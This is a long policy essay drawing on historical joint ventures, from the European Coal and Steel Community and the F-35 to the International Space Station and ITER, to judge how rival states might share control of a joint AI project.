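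AI Frontiers adds that AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. If so, AI should be easier to bargain over than the bomb was, because Chadefaux's and Fearon's models both allow peaceful deals when power shifts in small steps. Britain had no bomb in 1946, but a country whose AI is six months behind may still be able to defend itself, unless there is an intelligence explosion.

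## Coal, steel and joint armies in Europe

After 1945 France feared that a defeated Germany would grow strong again, whereas Britain and Iran had wanted a share of what a stronger partner was building. German armies had invaded France in 1870, 1914 and 1940, and West Germany had enough people and industry to outgrow France once the Allied occupation ended. France was in the position of Fearon's declining state, and German promises of restraint could not fully reassure it. French governments therefore proposed joint control of German coal and steel, and then of German soldiers. The peace has lasted, so this may be the most encouraging precedent for states sharing AI, though joint control may deserve only a small part of the credit.

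### Pooling coal and steel

Arms makers needed steel, steelmakers needed coal, and Germany's Ruhr region was rich in coal and steelworks. At first the Allies supervised the Ruhr. But by 1949 the United States clearly planned to create a sovereign Germany largely free of outside control, according to *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007). France would soon lose its hold on German industry, so it made sense for France to trade that hold for something while it still had value.

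On 9 May 1950, Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and Germany place their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an arrangement other countries could join. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation's text of *The Declaration of 9 May 1950*, this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". A government preparing for war would have to expand its steelworks, and could hardly do so unnoticed if a common body monitored every member's output and investment. If the two countries' mills came to rely on each other's coal, a war would also shut down part of each country's arms industry.

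Germany gained too, because rules that also bound France would replace controls that bound only Germany. However, *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) describes the negotiated result as a series of familiar political deals in which France was determined to limit the advantages of German heavy industry.

The six countries that later founded Euratom signed the treaty in 1951. On paper, it gave the High Authority considerable powers over the Coal and Steel Community:

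- It could make companies publish their prices, and fine those that broke the rules.
- It could help to pay for new plants, or prohibit investments that relied on illegal subsidies.
- It could ban cartels and block mergers that aimed at dominating the market.
- In a "manifest crisis", it could set production quotas.

The Dutch had insisted on a Council of Ministers, which had to approve the most important measures. Approval normally required a majority of the six governments, including at least one that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel. Only France and West Germany produced that much, so neither could block a measure if the other was part of a majority in favor.

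The High Authority had decision rights over coal and steel but did not have custody of the mines and mills, which stayed where they were, with their existing owners. A German government that defied the rules would still have had the Ruhr.

### The powers in practice

Alter and Steinberg conclude that the Community was "mainly a paper tiger" and remark that its rules really bound only the High Authority. The French government kept controlling steel prices in breach of the treaty. West Germany delayed breaking up its steel companies and had abandoned the effort by 1958, and Italy kept its exemptions after they should have ended. So many companies ignored their own published prices that the High Authority decided to allow deviations of up to 2.5%. French and Italian producers challenged this decision in the Community's court, which ruled it illegal.

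In 1959 Europe had far more coal than it could sell, and the High Authority asked the governments to declare a manifest crisis. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted the High Authority's help. West Germany, France and Italy refused, arguing that national governments should decide how to deal with the problem. With the vote tied, the request could pass only if both large producers supported it, so it failed.

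The governments did declare a manifest crisis in steel in 1981, after years of expensive national rescues had failed. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's job, could then set compulsory quotas for about 80% of steel products. Even so, governments went on rescuing their own companies, and cheating on prices continued. Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why the governments agreed this time. One is that the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so members could grant strong powers without worrying that the Commission would keep them for ever. An expiry date could also be useful for a joint AI project.

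This record doesn't prove that the High Authority would have failed against a threatening Germany. The treaty's drafters expected a shortage that Germany could exploit, but it never came. In 1959 France and West Germany were on the same side, so nobody found out what the other members would do if Germany alone broke the rules in a way that frightened them. But the members did learn that the High Authority could act only when enough of them wanted it to, so a nervous French government could not have relied on it to do much without their support.

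The historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, also found that the Community had little economic effect. But he credits the Schuman Plan with starting the Franco-German partnership and ending the contest to dominate heavy industry, which had wrecked every attempt to reorganise Europe since 1918. On this view, Germany's agreement to common rules changed what its neighbours expected of it, even though governments often ignored the rules. Alter and Steinberg accept that this assurance mattered politically. They also suggest that later integration was easier to accept because the High Authority had been willing to back down.

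According to Poelmans's *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*, the Community's main aim was to keep West German coal and steel from ever returning to their prewar capacities. In 1960 West Germany made about 34 million tonnes of steel, roughly twice as much as France. The industrial recovery France had feared took place, yet France did not prepare for war, either because it had come to trust West Germany or because something else was protecting it.

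Steel had also become less important in war, since no amount of German steel could offset France's atomic bomb. A joint AI project could have the same problem if its members shared their data centres and better algorithms then made the number of chips matter much less.

### German soldiers without a German army

A month after Schuman's offer, North Korea invaded South Korea. The United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe against a similar attack by the Soviet Union, but France wanted to avoid a new German army. In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army in which German soldiers would serve in the smallest possible units. Other members could keep some forces of their own, but West Germany would have no separate army, general staff or defence ministry.

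The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. The treaty would have put soldiers in national units of about 13,000 men, roughly a division, because very small mixed units would have been hard to command. Larger corps would have combined units from different countries. A joint executive would have run a common budget, bought the equipment and licensed arms production. A German division that tried to break away would have lost the corps that supplied it and the staff that commanded it.

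France doubted that this would be enough. On the day of the signing, Britain and the United States declared that they would regard any threat to the Community's unity as a threat to their own security. France wanted this declaration mainly in case West Germany pulled out. The joint army was meant to protect France from German soldiers, but it already depended on outside powers to keep its members together.

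The French National Assembly rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264. France would have had to merge much of its own army to bind Germany's, just after losing a war in Indochina that had kept many of its best troops away from Europe. Britain had refused to join, so many deputies expected West Germany to dominate. France would also have needed permission to produce more than 500 grams of plutonium a year, making it difficult to build a bomb. The Soviet threat had also seemed less urgent since Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953.

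The governments agreed on a substitute within two months:

| | Defence Community (1952) | Settlement of October 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| German soldiers | National divisions inside a joint army | A national army, with its combat forces under NATO command |
| Size of the German force | 12 divisions | The same ceiling |
| Weapons | A joint executive licenses arms production in every member state | West Germany gives up making atomic, biological and chemical weapons on its territory, and needs its partners' approval for some others |
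| Outside support | A British and American declaration | Britain promises to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent |

Britain promised not to withdraw these forces against the wishes of most of its partners, except in an overseas emergency or under financial strain. The commitment was fairly loose, and by the end of the decade Britain had cut its army in Germany from about 77,000 soldiers to about 55,000 with its partners' consent. But soldiers already in Germany would have been involved in any fighting from the start. In December 1954, four months after France refused to merge its army with West Germany's, the French parliament approved West German rearmament on these terms.

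### A fleet that needed America's permission

In the early 1960s, American officials worried that West Germany would want its own nuclear weapons. They proposed the multilateral force, a NATO fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, which several countries would own together. Each ship's crew would come from at least three of those countries, so no government could take a ship just by giving orders to its own sailors.

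The US Navy tried mixed crews on a destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, in 1964 and 1965. Americans served alongside sailors from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey, and the navy judged the trial a success. Mixed crews can do routine military work, and have flown NATO's radar aircraft since the 1980s. But the trial could not test the fleet's main weakness, that nobody could fire the missiles without American consent.

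Many West Germans doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. Suppose they put the chance that the president would use nuclear weapons at 60%. A fleet that needed the president's permission to fire could not raise that chance. If two other governments also had to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that the fleet would fire would fall to 49% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). Giving up the American veto would have removed this weakness but also given West Germany a say in firing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and several of America's own allies strongly opposed that, and American law prohibited it.

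President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet in December 1964. Two years later, NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear plans without controlling the weapons.

Mutual vetoes work well if members mostly fear one another's use of a weapon, but they do little for a member that needs the weapon for its own defence. For example, an ally that wanted to use a joint AI to stop a cyberattack could do so only if no other member objected.

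### American troops and a common enemy

Western Europe stayed at peace even though the High Authority hardly used its powers and the joint army and joint fleet were never created. An obvious alternative explanation for the peace is the American army, which had around 400,000 troops in Europe by the mid-1950s. These troops protected France against both West Germany and the Soviet Union, and gave West Germany less reason to seek nuclear weapons. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the European settlement depended on American forces staying and West Germany not acquiring nuclear weapons.

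The political scientist Sebastian Rosato, in *Europe United* (2011), puts more weight on the common enemy, arguing that Western Europeans integrated because they were too weak to balance Soviet power separately. The timing partly supports this. The plan for a joint army was a response to the Korean War, and France rejected it once the danger seemed to have eased.

But fear of the Soviet Union cannot fully explain this cooperation. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States cut its forces in Europe to about 100,000, and France and Germany responded by creating a common currency. By then they had been partners for forty years, both were democracies and France had nuclear weapons, so it is impossible to say how much each of these mattered. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that American troops made cooperation safe in the early years, and it then became normal enough to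 continue with fewer troops.

A joint AI project would lack much of this. No outside power could protect the United States and China from each other as America protected France and Germany. In a coalition like MacAskill's, the strongest military power would itself be the member that most needed restraining. AI that threatened to escape human control could become a common threat, but only if both governments feared it more than they feared each other.

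### Merging armies after civil wars

Former enemies inside one country often have no reliable protector either. Barbara Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through bargaining, compared with 20% of civil wars. She attributes the difference to a commitment problem. A civil war usually has to end with one national army, so the rebels must give up their weapons and can no longer punish the government for breaking the deal. She found that settlements were much more likely to succeed when outside powers promised to enforce them.

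Power sharing is another possible answer. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) studied 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of four kinds of power sharing each settlement included, covering political office, territory, the armed forces and economic resources. The more kinds it included, the more likely peace was to last. This is encouraging for joint projects, although 38 settlements is a small sample for separating the effect of sharing from other differences between the wars.

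Merging the armies does not look as useful by itself. In *Rebel–Military Integration and Civil War Termination* (2008), Katherine Glassmyer and Nicholas Sambanis examined a larger set of civil wars since 1945 and found that agreements to bring rebels into the national army had not generally made peace more durable. They blame poor design and incomplete implementation. They may be right, but causation could also run the other way, since a government already planning to fight again has little reason to complete the merger.

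Warring sides may also be more likely to choose sharing when their war is easier to settle. Imagine 100 wars, half of them easy to settle, with an 80% chance of lasting peace, and half hard, with a 40% chance. Suppose sharing has no effect, but the two sides adopt it in 40 of the easy cases and only 10 of the hard ones. Peace would then last in 72% of the cases with sharing and 48% of those without. A researcher who could not tell easy cases from hard ones might credit the 24-percentage-point gap to sharing. The bias could also be in the other direction, if mediators push hardest for sharing where the two sides trust each other least.

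Individual cases show that merged armies and peace can be only loosely connected. Mozambique's 1992 agreement called for an army of 30,000, half from each side. Only about 12,000 soldiers joined, yet the peace held for two decades. Angola's 1991 agreement also planned a joint army, but the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi kept many troops out of it, much as a country in a joint AI project might keep a parallel project of its own. He went back to war after losing the 1992 election.

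In Rwanda, a 1993 agreement promised Tutsi-led rebels 40% of the soldiers in a merged army and half of its officers. Hutu extremists, who stood to lose their hold on power, began the genocide in April 1994. The agreement was far from the only cause, but sharing power is dangerous when it takes a great deal from people who are still strong enough to fight. A joint AI project that required the lead state to give up its advantage all at once could face similar but milder resistance from that state's own army or companies.

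### What Turkey lost with the F-35

Allies who build a weapon together worry about depending on each other, but rarely about fighting each other with it. Workshare (who makes which parts), design authority (who makes the final design decisions) and access to the software determine how much they depend on each other. Several countries are partners in the American F-35 fighter, but the United States makes the final decisions on its design and software.

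Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002, made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts and ordered 100 jets. It also bought the Russian S-400 air defence system, and the first parts arrived in July 2019. Within days the United States announced it was removing Turkey from the programme because, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019), Russia would use the S-400 to learn about the F-35's advanced capabilities. Turkey would not receive the 100 jets, according to AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019).

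A Pentagon official quoted by Bianet said the other partners were "aligned" with the decision to remove Turkey from the F-35 program. In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the decision a "unilateral step" and complained that nobody had answered Turkey's proposal for a working group with NATO.

Turkey's share of the production work gave it little protection. A Pentagon official estimated that Turkey would lose about $9 billion in profits over the aircraft's life, while moving the work to the United States would cost the Pentagon $500–600 million, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By these estimates, the break cost Turkey at least 15 times as much as it cost the Pentagon. Turkey's factories could still slow the separation, and the Pentagon kept buying some Turkish parts until 2022. Turkey had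 already formally received its first jets, but they were in the United States for pilot training and never left.

Turkey is still outside the programme. On a visit to Ankara in July 2026, President Trump said that the United States would lift its sanctions on Turkey and decide about the F-35, according to Xinhua's *Trump says to lift sanctions on Türkiye, consider selling F-35s* (2026). President Erdogan said Turkey had already received a commitment on five aircraft. An expert in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *FPRI Experts React* (2026) warned that the old barriers remained, among them that Turkey still had the Russian system and was unpopular in Congress.

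Partners in good standing also depend on the United States. Britain was the largest foreign funder of the aircraft's development, and British industry makes about 15% of each jet by value. In 2006 Britain threatened to withdraw unless it got the access it needed to operate and upgrade its jets independently. It received assurances, but the United States has kept the full source code to itself. The jets also need regularly updated files on enemy radars and missiles, which specialists prepare at laboratories in the United States.

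In 2025 the American office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the jet had a kill switch. But without updates and spare parts, an ally's jets would still become less useful every month. Partners in a joint AI project would be in a similar position if they received copies of a model but relied on one member for every new version.

### The joint European fighter

France and Germany tried to build a fighter without such a dominant partner. President Macron and Chancellor Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The system was meant to combine a fighter with drones and a secure data network, and to cost about €100 billion. Each country would do a third of the work. The French company Dassault would lead on the fighter, while Airbus would represent Germany and Spain.

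Dassault and Airbus never agreed on what leading the fighter project meant. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, told FlightGlobal that France had been promised leadership in 2018, before Spain joined. He wanted to choose the subcontractors and assign the work according to need. *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* (Tran, 2025) reports that German critics thought Dassault was after 80% of the work, and that Trappier denied this. *Dassault's stance on FCAS echoes 1980s dispute that led to Rafale*, in Air Data News, compares the argument with an earlier one, in which France made its own jet after leaving the group that went on to build the Eurofighter.

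France could make such demands because it had a better alternative. RUSI's *FCAS*, written shortly before the project collapsed, points out that French industry can develop a fighter and its engine, though France might struggle to pay for them. Germany had a much larger defence budget but had not developed a fighter outside a multinational project since 1945. Splitting the work equally therefore didn't make the partners equally dependent on each other. France already had most of the knowledge it needed, and sharing design authority would have helped Germany catch up.

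The governments deserve some of the blame too. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026) argues that their biggest mistake was never settling what the aircraft was for. France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither. In September 2025, eight years after the launch, Trappier told a French parliamentary commission that the partners still had not agreed on the jet's size. All the contractors on the fighter had to agree, so nobody could settle these arguments for them.

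Work on the engine went better. France's Safran and Germany's MTU Aero formed an equally owned company and agreed in advance that MTU would build the front of the engine and Safran the rear. Both companies were used to joint ventures, and an engine has parts that separate teams can develop. Archambault notes that the basic design of an aircraft is much harder to divide. Work on the engine still stalled eventually, because the engine had to fit a fighter that did not exist.

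Members of a joint AI project could divide up chip supply, data centres and safety testing fairly easily. But training a frontier model involves thousands of connected choices. If the lead state's company always makes them, the other members may end up like the F-35's buyers. If every member has to agree, a rival with one decision-maker could overtake them.

Macron and Chancellor Merz gave up on the joint fighter in June 2026 after months of deadlock (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Spain's defence minister complained that industry's interests had come before Europe's security, according to Space War's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*. Germany had already decided to buy some F-35s, which DW says are for NATO's nuclear missions, so it will depend on American software for that role.

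In October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, invited Germany to join the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing. The head of Airbus said his company could take part (Euronews, *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse*, 2026). Germany's other option is a new project for the early 2040s, led by Airbus with other European partners. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027 (aero.de, *Pistorius*, 2026). He first wants to check that German membership would not delay the British-led jet too much. RUSI expects German industry to demand an equal share and a real say over the design, which would reopen the bargain the three founders have already made.

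## Joint projects between adversaries in space and fusion

France and Germany could not agree on a joint fighter even as allies, but American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in 1975, during the Cold War. The United States and Russia have kept running the International Space Station together through the war in Ukraine, and both belong, with China, to ITER, a project to build a large fusion reactor in France. The rivals' projects show what they have been willing to build together and whether it improved how they treated each other.

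### The Apollo–Soyuz docking

Space was an awkward field for cooperation, because a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* reports that American offers in the 1960s achieved little. The two countries exchanged weather data under a 1962 agreement, but the Soviet data arrived late and were of poor quality. They also agreed to publish a study of space medicine, which did not come out until 1975. The United States hoped that cooperation in space would improve relations more broadly, while the Soviet Union wanted to settle disarmament and other disputes first.

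Relations had improved by May 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz. NASA wanted flight experience before its space shuttle was ready, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Soviet Union had lost the race to the moon and wanted to show that its technology was still as good as America's. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the official aim was to demonstrate that rescue in space was possible.

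The two sides shared the docking system and the procedures for using it. In earlier systems, one spacecraft pushed a probe into a socket on the other. The new design was "androgynous", with matching rings, so either craft could play the active part. Each country built its own version to agreed dimensions, so neither had to teach the other how to make its hardware. The American version absorbed the shock of docking with hydraulics and the Soviet one with an electromechanical system. In *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, Jenks writes that the engineers knew they were serving political goals as well as technical ones.

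NASA also built an airlock module to go between the two cabins, which had different air. Three astronauts and two cosmonauts spent nearly two days on joint activities and carried out five joint experiments, according to NASA.

Both countries kept their rockets and military programmes to themselves. The Soviet Union also disclosed its failures selectively. In August 1974 the crew of Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Soviet space station. According to *The Partnership*, a history of the project, a Soviet general told reporters in Houston that the flight had tested automatic docking for future supply ships. Moscow concealed for years that the station was military and armed with a cannon.

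Cooperation faded after the Apollo–Soyuz flight. NASA moved its team to the shuttle, and the two governments discussed docking a shuttle with a Soviet station but never did. *Soviet space cooperation* attributes a "sudden and precipitous downturn" in relations to the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1982 the United States let the space agreement expire in protest at martial law in Poland. Ending the agreement did very little harm to either country, because neither had built anything that needed the other to keep it working. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

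### Why Russia joined the space station

The partners in the International Space Station, now the best-known joint project between rivals, did not think of themselves as rivals when they agreed to it. The United States, Canada, Japan and several European countries had been planning a permanent space station since the 1980s, and in October 1993 they considered an American proposal to invite Russia. ESA's *Joint statement on potential Russian involvement in the Space Station* (1993) attributed the proposal to a "dramatically changed international situation". The Soviet Union had collapsed two years earlier, and the United States hoped that Russia was becoming a friend.

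Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, describe several American motives for inviting Russia to join the space station. The station would benefit from Russian experience, and Russian engineers with civilian work would have less reason to sell their skills to hostile governments. The invitation also helped the station in Congress. In June 1993 the House of Representatives had approved money for it by 216 votes to 215. A year later, with Russia included, the margin was more than a hundred.

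Another aim was to stop Russia from exporting missile technology. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos had agreed to supply India with cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, and the knowledge to make them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* puts the contract at an estimated $350 million. The United States objected that India could use the technology for missiles. Indian scientists answered that no country had used such an engine in a ballistic missile, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face*.

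Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, told parliament that staying on good terms with the United States would bring in about $600 million. Russia suspended its rocket engine contract with India in October 1993, as The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) recounts, two months before its formal invitation to join the space station. It later agreed to sell India seven finished engines without the technology. But The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that Indian scientists said they already had the drawings, so some of the knowledge had probably reached India before the United States persuaded Russia to change the deal.

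It is less clear how much the station restrained Russian exports after that. In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar gathered the views of ten specialists, in an assessment that NASA paid for but did not control. Most thought the partnership had helped. One noted that hardly any of the main Russian contractors on the station had been publicly implicated in serious export violations. This could be because the contracts gave those companies something to lose, or because NASA preferred to work with the more careful ones. Another specialist thought the effect on proliferation was "hardly significant", and a third said Russia's business with Iran was too lucrative for the space programme to stop.

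In 2000 Congress barred most new American payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was preventing weapons technology from reaching Iran. In 2005 it made an exception because NASA would soon need to buy seats on Soyuz. The partnership was supposed to give the United States influence over Russian exports, but by then it had made it harder for the United States to punish Russia for them.

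### Dependence built into the hardware

The station can't work normally without both of its main partners. Thin air at its altitude slowly drags it down. The Russian modules and the Russian cargo ships docked to them have the engines to push it back up and to move it out of the way of debris. The American side has the large solar panels that supply most of the electricity, including some for the Russian side. It also has gyroscopes that turn the station without using fuel, although Russian thrusters have to help when the gyroscopes reach their limit.

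No other project between rivals has come as close to joint custody as the International Space Station. If Russia withdrew, the United States would have to find another way to keep the station in orbit, and if the United States withdrew, Russia would lose power and much of the control system. A partner that broke the arrangement would therefore damage its own laboratory, even if no court or treaty punished it.

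The dependence first caused trouble when Russia ran short of money and delivered its main living and propulsion module in 2000, about two years late. NASA had a US Navy laboratory prepare a backup propulsion module, but never launched it.

A more serious dependence developed later by accident. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, leaving Russia's Soyuz as the only way to take people to the station. The price of a seat rose from a little over $20 million in the mid-2000s to about $90 million in 2020. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its other contacts with Russia but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested the Americans send their astronauts up by trampoline. He also threatened to end Russia's part in the station in 2020 and to stop selling engines for American military launches.

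Russia carried out neither threat, but American policy changed anyway. Congress restricted the use of Russian engines for military launches, and American companies developed a replacement. In May 2020 SpaceX took two astronauts to the station in its Crew Dragon spacecraft, ending Russia's nine-year monopoly on crew transport. Russia's threats had given the Americans another reason to end that monopoly.

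The station survived an even worse crisis in 2022. When Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, Rogozin, by then head of the space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe. In July his successor said Russia would leave after 2024. But that same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed that each would regularly carry one of the other's crew on its spacecraft, without payment. That way, if either spacecraft is grounded, at least one American and one Russian should still be on board to look after their own country's systems.

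The two governments have kept extending the partnership. In July 2026 they agreed to run the station until 2030 instead of 2028, although air leaks had recently strained relations between their agencies (The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026)). In October the head of Roscosmos said they had extended the seat exchanges to 2030 at the Americans' request (Anadolu Agency's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı*). The partnership may last even longer, since Russia is discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, and in March a Senate committee approved a bill with the same end date (SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026)).

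Both sides are also preparing to operate without each other. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and a SpaceX ship did in 2024. NASA has hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down, a job it once expected to leave to Russian ships. Russia plans to start launching its own station in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). The two sides still cooperate even though they depend on each other less in some ways, perhaps because the station is still useful and neither gains much by wrecking it.

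The hardware seems to have protected the station itself quite well, but it did nothing visible to protect Ukraine. Losing the station was never likely to stop Russia from fighting. NASA spends roughly $3 billion a year on it, while Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after the invasion. Russia may not have expected to lose access to that much, but it kept fighting after it had.

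A joint AI project could copy the space station by giving each member a part that the others need. MacAskill's split keys are one way to do this. But a stolen model, unlike a space station, would need no upkeep from the other members. A member could also look for another supplier, as the United States did over nine years, and a very capable AI might help it find one much faster.

### A fusion reactor made of everyone's parts

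ITER is an experimental reactor meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can produce useful amounts of energy. It will use magnets to hold extremely hot gas inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. The goal is to get 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

The ITER fusion project began as a gesture between the superpowers at their Geneva summit in November 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan called for international work on fusion. The Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan began designing a reactor together in 1988. Congress stopped funding the American share in 1998, and the United States left the project in 1999. It returned in 2003, having lost little by its absence, and signed the 2006 treaty as a full member alongside China, South Korea and India.

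Under the treaty, Europe pays about 45% of the construction costs and the six other members pay about 9% each. Nuclear Engineering International explains that members contribute mostly in kind, by making components. Every member has a right to the scientific results and can use the knowledge the project generates for its own public research. Members are meant to learn from the project, whereas companies in joint ventures often worry that a partner will learn too much. Six of the members made superconducting wire for the same set of magnets because each wanted its own industry to know how to make it.

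Building a machine this way is expensive. Parts from different countries have to fit together almost perfectly, and some did not. In a presentation, Becoulet attributes the delays to late deliveries, quality problems, issues with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the 2024 schedule added about €5 billion to the cost. According to ITER's *Baseline press conference summary* (2024), the first research should now begin in 2034, and operation with the fuel needed for high fusion power in 2039, which would be 54 years after the summit. When ITER's director, Barabaschi (2025), described the plan, members' governments still had to approve even the new costs up to 2028.

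Russia has remained a member of the ITER fusion project throughout the war in Ukraine. One of its large magnets left St Petersburg in November 2022 and reached the site in France early the next year. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and without Russia the others would have had to replace parts it was already making. A member other than the European host may leave once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction costs. This rule is sensible for any joint project, though it deters only governments that care about the money they would owe.

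ITER's members can continue their own fusion work. China has been building a smaller reactor called BEST, and the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems one called SPARC. Both reactors were scheduled to start operating years before ITER. If a member's own reactor works first, ITER may lose some of its scientific value, but nobody else will be in danger. Members can therefore tolerate the kind of parallel projects that would ruin a joint AI laboratory.

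They have also left out the kind of fusion research that matters most for weapons. At its own National Ignition Facility in California, the United States uses powerful lasers to study conditions like those inside a hydrogen bomb. Governments had declassified most research on magnetic fusion by 1958, after finding it much harder than they had hoped and of little military use.

### Where governments have refused or stopped

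The United States has never invited China to join the space station. Since 2011, Congress's Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money to collaborate "bilaterally in any way with China" (quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*). NASA can get an exception only if Congress authorises the work and the FBI certifies it, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026). Supporters of the ban worry that China would use shared research for military purposes.

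China built its own space station instead and completed it in 2022. It had learned a good deal from Russia; as one of Logsdon and Millar's specialists pointed out, China based its Shenzhou spacecraft on the Russian Soyuz. The ban may have kept China from acquiring some American knowledge, but it also means that the United States has no project with China that either country would be sorry to lose. An American government that wanted to build OpenSeek would face a law that makes it difficult for the two countries to share even civilian space research.

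CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many people cite as a model for AI, began working with Soviet scientists in 1967. The relationship survived the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, but not that of Ukraine. In December 2023, CERN's council decided to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024 (CERN (2023)). About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that the break affected about 500 scientists, and that around 90 had moved to laboratories elsewhere to continue their work. CERN kept its separate agreement with an international institute near Moscow, although critics of the war had wanted CERN to end that too.

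Russia was not a full member of CERN, so the council could remove it simply by letting a five-year agreement expire. CERN could also run its accelerator without Russia. Removing Russia from ITER or the space station would have been much harder.

### What rivals choose to share

| | Military value | Need for partners | Ease of leaving | Effect on the wider rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo–Soyuz | Low, since each side kept its rockets to itself | None after the flight | Very easy | A symbol of better relations that faded with them |
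| Space station | Low for the station, higher for the companies that built it | High, but falling as each side finds substitutes | Hard | Some restraint on missile exports in the 1990s, but none visible over Ukraine |
| ITER | Low | High for components and money | Possible after ten years, with construction costs still owed | Little visible |
| CERN and Russia | Low | Fairly low for CERN, higher for Russian scientists | Easy once the agreement expired | Little visible |

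The need for partners partly explains which projects survived. Russia stayed in the two projects that relied on its hardware and lost its place in the one that did not. But in 2022 the European Space Agency ended its cooperation with Russia on a Mars rover, even though the rover was almost ready to launch on a Russian rocket and the break meant a delay of about six years.

All of these projects had low military value, which probably helps explain why the rivals agreed to them. Kennedy's most ambitious offer, a joint expedition to the moon, came to nothing. He made it in 1963, when the moon was the main prize in the contest for prestige, and the Soviet Union agreed to a joint flight only after the Americans had won that race. The superpowers had likewise rejected joint control of atomic energy while it could still decide which of them was stronger. Even the bargain over India's rocket engines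 required Russia to give up only a sale to another country and did not restrict its own missiles.

Adversaries have mostly shared projects that would not decide the contest between them, so the survival of those projects is weak evidence that a decisive project would survive. A joint AI laboratory could probably last for decades if its models mattered about as much to national power as a space station does. But Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory because they expect its models to matter far more.

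## Multinational staff and divided loyalties

A joint AI project could mix its staff much more thoroughly than the space station does, with people from every member writing code, running the data centres and approving new models. Each government would have its own people inside the project to keep it informed. These staff would also learn how to build the system, so no member would be the only one able to build it. A state that seized the machines might struggle to run them if the foreign engineers went home.

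These benefits depend on whom the staff obey. A government may feel safer with loyal officials inside the project, but its partners will wonder whether those officials have other tasks there.

### Whether international officials can be neutral

In 1960 and 1961, the United Nations argued bitterly over whether its Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, was impartial. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought Hammarskjöld was favouring the West in the Congo crisis. The Soviet Union wanted to replace him with a "troika" of a communist, a Westerner and a neutral, each with a veto, according to Papers Past's *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*. In a conversation preserved in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, Khrushchev said that an international army under Hammarskjöld would in effect be under American command. A state that had given up its own frontier AI could have the same worry about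 whoever ran the joint project.

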